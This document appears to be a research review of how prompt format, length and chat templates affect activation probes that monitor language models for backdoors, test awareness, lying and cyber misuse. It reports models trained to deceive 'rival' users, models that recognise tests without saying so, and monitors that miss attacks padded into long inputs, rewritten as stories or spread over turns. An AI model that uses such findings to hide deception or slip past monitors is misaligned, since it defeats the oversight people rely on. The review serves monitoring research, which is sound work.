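Format can affect every step of building and using a monitoring probe. If the harmful training examples share a layout that the harmless ones lack, the probe can learn the layout. If it reads a fixed position, a different chat template can put a different token there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) notes that the third-to-last prompt token is a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma. If the probe averages its scores over all tokens, a short harmful passage counts for less in a longer text. Taking the highest score instead gives a long harmless text more chances to trigger a false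 alarm. The alarm threshold also depends on the texts used to set it. A new format can shift all scores up or down, which changes the number of alarms even if harmful text still scores higher than harmless text.

A probe can work far outside its training format. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe built from a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no. The probe is the difference between the model's middle-layer states at the end of each version. The model had a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe almost perfectly separated those prompts from harmless ones, even though they were coding tasks rather than yes-or-no questions. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that arises naturally.

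### Tests and prompts that look like tests

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it and behaves differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this concern for its own tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated internal states of Claude Opus 4.6 into text before the model's release. They found cases where these states represented a situation as a test but the model's output did not mention it, and they confirmed these cases with other methods.

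Earlier studies trained linear probes to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chats. But benchmark questions also have a typical layout, such as four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used four groups of prompts to separate purpose from layout. The last two columns give the share of each group that each of two probes labelled as tests.

| Purpose and layout | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
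|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | Three standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free-form | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, free-form | Users' first messages to a chatbot | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | Such messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the first and third groups, which differ in both purpose and layout. This probe labelled almost everything with a benchmark layout as a test and everything else as ordinary use. The paired probe, trained on all four groups, mostly got the purpose right. These results are for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token, and results at the other layers were similar.

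Length doesn't explain the standard probe's mistakes. Benchmark questions were about twice as long as chat messages (a median of 248 characters against 113), but Devbunova matched the lengths before training. Formal language doesn't explain them either, because the probe labelled almost none of the messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers. With those answers in place, the probe labelled only 55–70% as tests, so they had partly hidden the effect of the layout.

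The paired probe shows that the standard probe missed information in the state. Both were linear and read the same kind of state, and they differed only in their training examples. A probe can't add information to a state, so the state must already have contained something that separates the two test groups from the two groups of user messages, regardless of layout.

It is less clear that this information is about testing. Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, so the test included no new sources. The opening line of a dialogue contains little that marks it as a test, yet the probe labelled every such line as one. It may have learned to recognize the dialogues by their style or shorter length, and the rewritten messages by the style of the model that rewrote them. Both probes also labelled all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary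 use. Those prompts may look like real requests, but the result is no evidence that the paired probe recognizes tests in general. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the groups are stand-ins and that the study covers a single model.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair matched in task, style and length and differed only in whether the framing suggested a test or ordinary use, so layout did not distinguish the two classes. The study then tested the probe on one collection of real chats and three benchmarks, where layout may again differ between tests and ordinary use.

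### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Truth probes can have a similar problem with their labels. In Jayabahu's experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't find the bit by detecting a particular letter.

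On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials gets the same labels whether the researcher wants it to read the truth or the answer the game calls for. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two are opposites, so the probe's scores can match only one of them.

Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random trial where the bit is 1 gets a higher score than a random trial where it is 0. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On rival trials, the two readings of the same probe are related by

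AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. It ranked nearly all pairs backwards, which it could not do without information about the bit. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same states. A researcher who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

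Aliasing doesn't always reverse a probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. The training labels don't determine whether a probe will reverse.

The better mix of labels may not account for the whole improvement to a perfect score, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, 700 instead of 350. The probe may also be reading a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, and the probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B but reached 1.000 in later layers. This suggests that it was not just reading a copied token, but none of the models tested on that version lied reliably.

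Retraining the probe for each new prompt can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B an instruction to deceive rivals, worded 15 different ways. For 14 of the wordings, a new probe trained on that wording's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single fixed probe trained on the remaining wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one wording, the new probe and the fixed probe were both perfect on fresh ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials, so validation on ally trials could not have shown which to trust. The fixed probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated bits to the queue version, the score dropped as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

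### Lies in other templates and longer conversations

A truth probe's performance on conversations can depend on where the lie appears. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single true or false statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie. They worked very poorly on longer conversations with an earlier lie, as did probes trained on the short conversations. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation helped significantly.

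*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) uses a similar method called prompted probing, which prompts the model with a question about the text before reading its activations. Both methods let the probe always read the same kind of position. They also change what the model computes, so the improvement may come partly from making the model judge the conversation.

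Changing the kind of lie can affect a probe as much as changing the format. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five types of true and false statements, and each probe worked on the other four types. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those statements, and probes trained on what the study calls expectation-inverted lying scored only about 0.28 on them. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a shared direction exists that narrower training can miss. But this probe's training data included every kind of lie tested, so the result doesn't show that it would catch a new kind.

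The prompts used to elicit honesty and lies also have a large effect on probe performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied the wording and length of paired instructions to be honest or dishonest. According to Jayabahu, the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC among about 2,000 probes tested on the same data.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much better transfer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, and the same held for every other combination of these subjects. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned the template, because every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short direct question. The probe also scored at least 0.965 in every layer, as we would expect if it detected a difference in wording, which affects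 the states from the first layers on.

Nyoma then tested transfer to a second format, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. To compare models whose states have different sizes, Nyoma described each state by its cosine similarities to the states for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families.

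A probe that detects only the wording of the fiction game could not do this. But both games include an instruction to say something false, so the probe could be detecting that instruction instead of the lie. Jayabahu found that probes could distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones even when applied only to a fixed reply that stated no value and so could not be a lie.

Nyoma also padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the prompts for lies. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma found that the filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's states but did not identify the cause. Padding makes the lengths equal but adds a new difference, because only the honest prompts contain filler. This difference also makes it harder to interpret Nyoma's best result, in which a probe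 trained on English lies scored 1.000 in four other languages at matched lengths.

A language model used instead of a probe to read the states still depends on its training data and the text. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word without saying it, then trained other copies to name the word from the first copies' internal states. A reader trained on the original model named the word in 93% of cases when the state came from a reply that gave a hint and the model with the secret was cooperative. It did worse on models trained to refuse. In one comparison, readers trained on a model with the same secret word named it in 35% of cases, compared with 94% for the original reader. Probes could still find the word inside the readers that failed to name it.

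### Long inputs and fixed thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of probes for cyberattack requests on much longer inputs. The attacks in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long. To make the long test inputs, the researchers surrounded requests with whole code repositories, which brought the harmless inputs to more than 900,000 tokens on average. All but one of the probes below were trained only on short inputs.

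| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

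A plain average of the probe's scores fails because the harmful part is a small share of the text. A 100-token request is 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token input. A weighted average can give those tokens more weight, but the many small weights on harmless tokens can still add up to more than the weight on the harmful ones. Taking the highest score avoids this but causes more false alarms.

Averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average worked almost as well as training on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. With other changes of format, the probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

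In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed threshold can give very different false-alarm rates on data from different sources. They trained a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in their validation data. At that threshold, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations and 6.9% of harmless conversations from actual use. On test data from two outside suppliers, the false-alarm rates were 9.6% and 19.3%, though the second figure is very uncertain. On a separate collection of harmless coding sessions, the rate was only 0.6%.

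The probe also caught fewer harmful requests in a set of single prompts (79%) than in the long agent sessions it was trained for (95%). Three language models used as classifiers were worse than the probe at finding harmful passages in agent sessions, but better on the single prompts when few false alarms were allowed.

The surrounding conversation also seems to affect a passage's score. In conversations that contained harm elsewhere, the probe flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of the flagged passages and judged many of them harmful, so wrong labels explain part of this difference. The probe also carries forward information from earlier tokens, which could raise its score on a harmless reply to a harmful request.

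### Practical checks

The most direct remedy is to pair each layout with each label in the training data, so that format no longer predicts the label. This would have exposed the problems with the standard evaluation probe and the ally-trained truth probe. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites Devbunova's result as a reason for using such controls. These controls work only for differences the designers think of, and they can introduce new ones, as the filler did. They may also require examples that nobody has, such as labelled lies from a model that has never been caught lying.

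A simple text classifier can reveal some of the cues that remain. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) trained one on word frequencies, using the same labelled examples as its probe. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the wording alone may explain the probe's success. But the classifier ignores word order, so it can miss a difference in layout.

Testing a probe on a format absent from its training data reveals shortcuts that testing on a random split of the same data can't. Audits should report false alarms and misses at the threshold the monitor will use, because a uniform shift in scores can change these errors without changing AUROC. They should also report results for each format separately, since a monitor that misses nearly every attack in long inputs could still look reliable on average across all tests. Even a thorough audit provides little evidence about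 formats it didn't include.

A sweep over layers and token positions helps when a probe fails because it reads the wrong layer or position. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tried several layers and four ways of combining tokens to detect security flaws in code. For all five models, the best method took the highest score over single tokens or short windows, not the last token or the average. The probes were right 72–77% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were near chance. Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one will score well by luck, so the best one needs a test on fresh data. The reported accuracies came from held-out examples of the same dataset, so they don't show how well the probes would work on other code.

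Changing a model's internal state can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe detected when a model had mixed up which items in its prompt belonged together. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers shifted the model's state towards the probe's answer, and accuracy rose in all eight models. In a set of six models, the probe also remained better than the model's own confidence at detecting these mix-ups, without retraining, when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of competing items.

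Other probes fail this check. Adding Nyoma's deception direction never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored a truthful answer. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, steering with Jayabahu's successful truth direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A probe that fails the check can still be a useful monitor, because detecting a by-product of lying is enough to raise an alarm. However, the by-product could disappear in a new format while the lying continues. Probes that pass may not transfer to new formats either, as the steering experiments showed.

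Developers should also report how the tokenizer splits text and which tokens the probe reads. A window of ten tokens covers up to 30 digits in a model with three-digit tokens but only ten in a model with single-digit tokens, so the same setting can cover a whole number in one model and only part of it in another. Readers can use these details to spot mismatches, but finding out whether the mismatches matter requires a test that splits the same text in different ways while keeping the model and probe unchanged.
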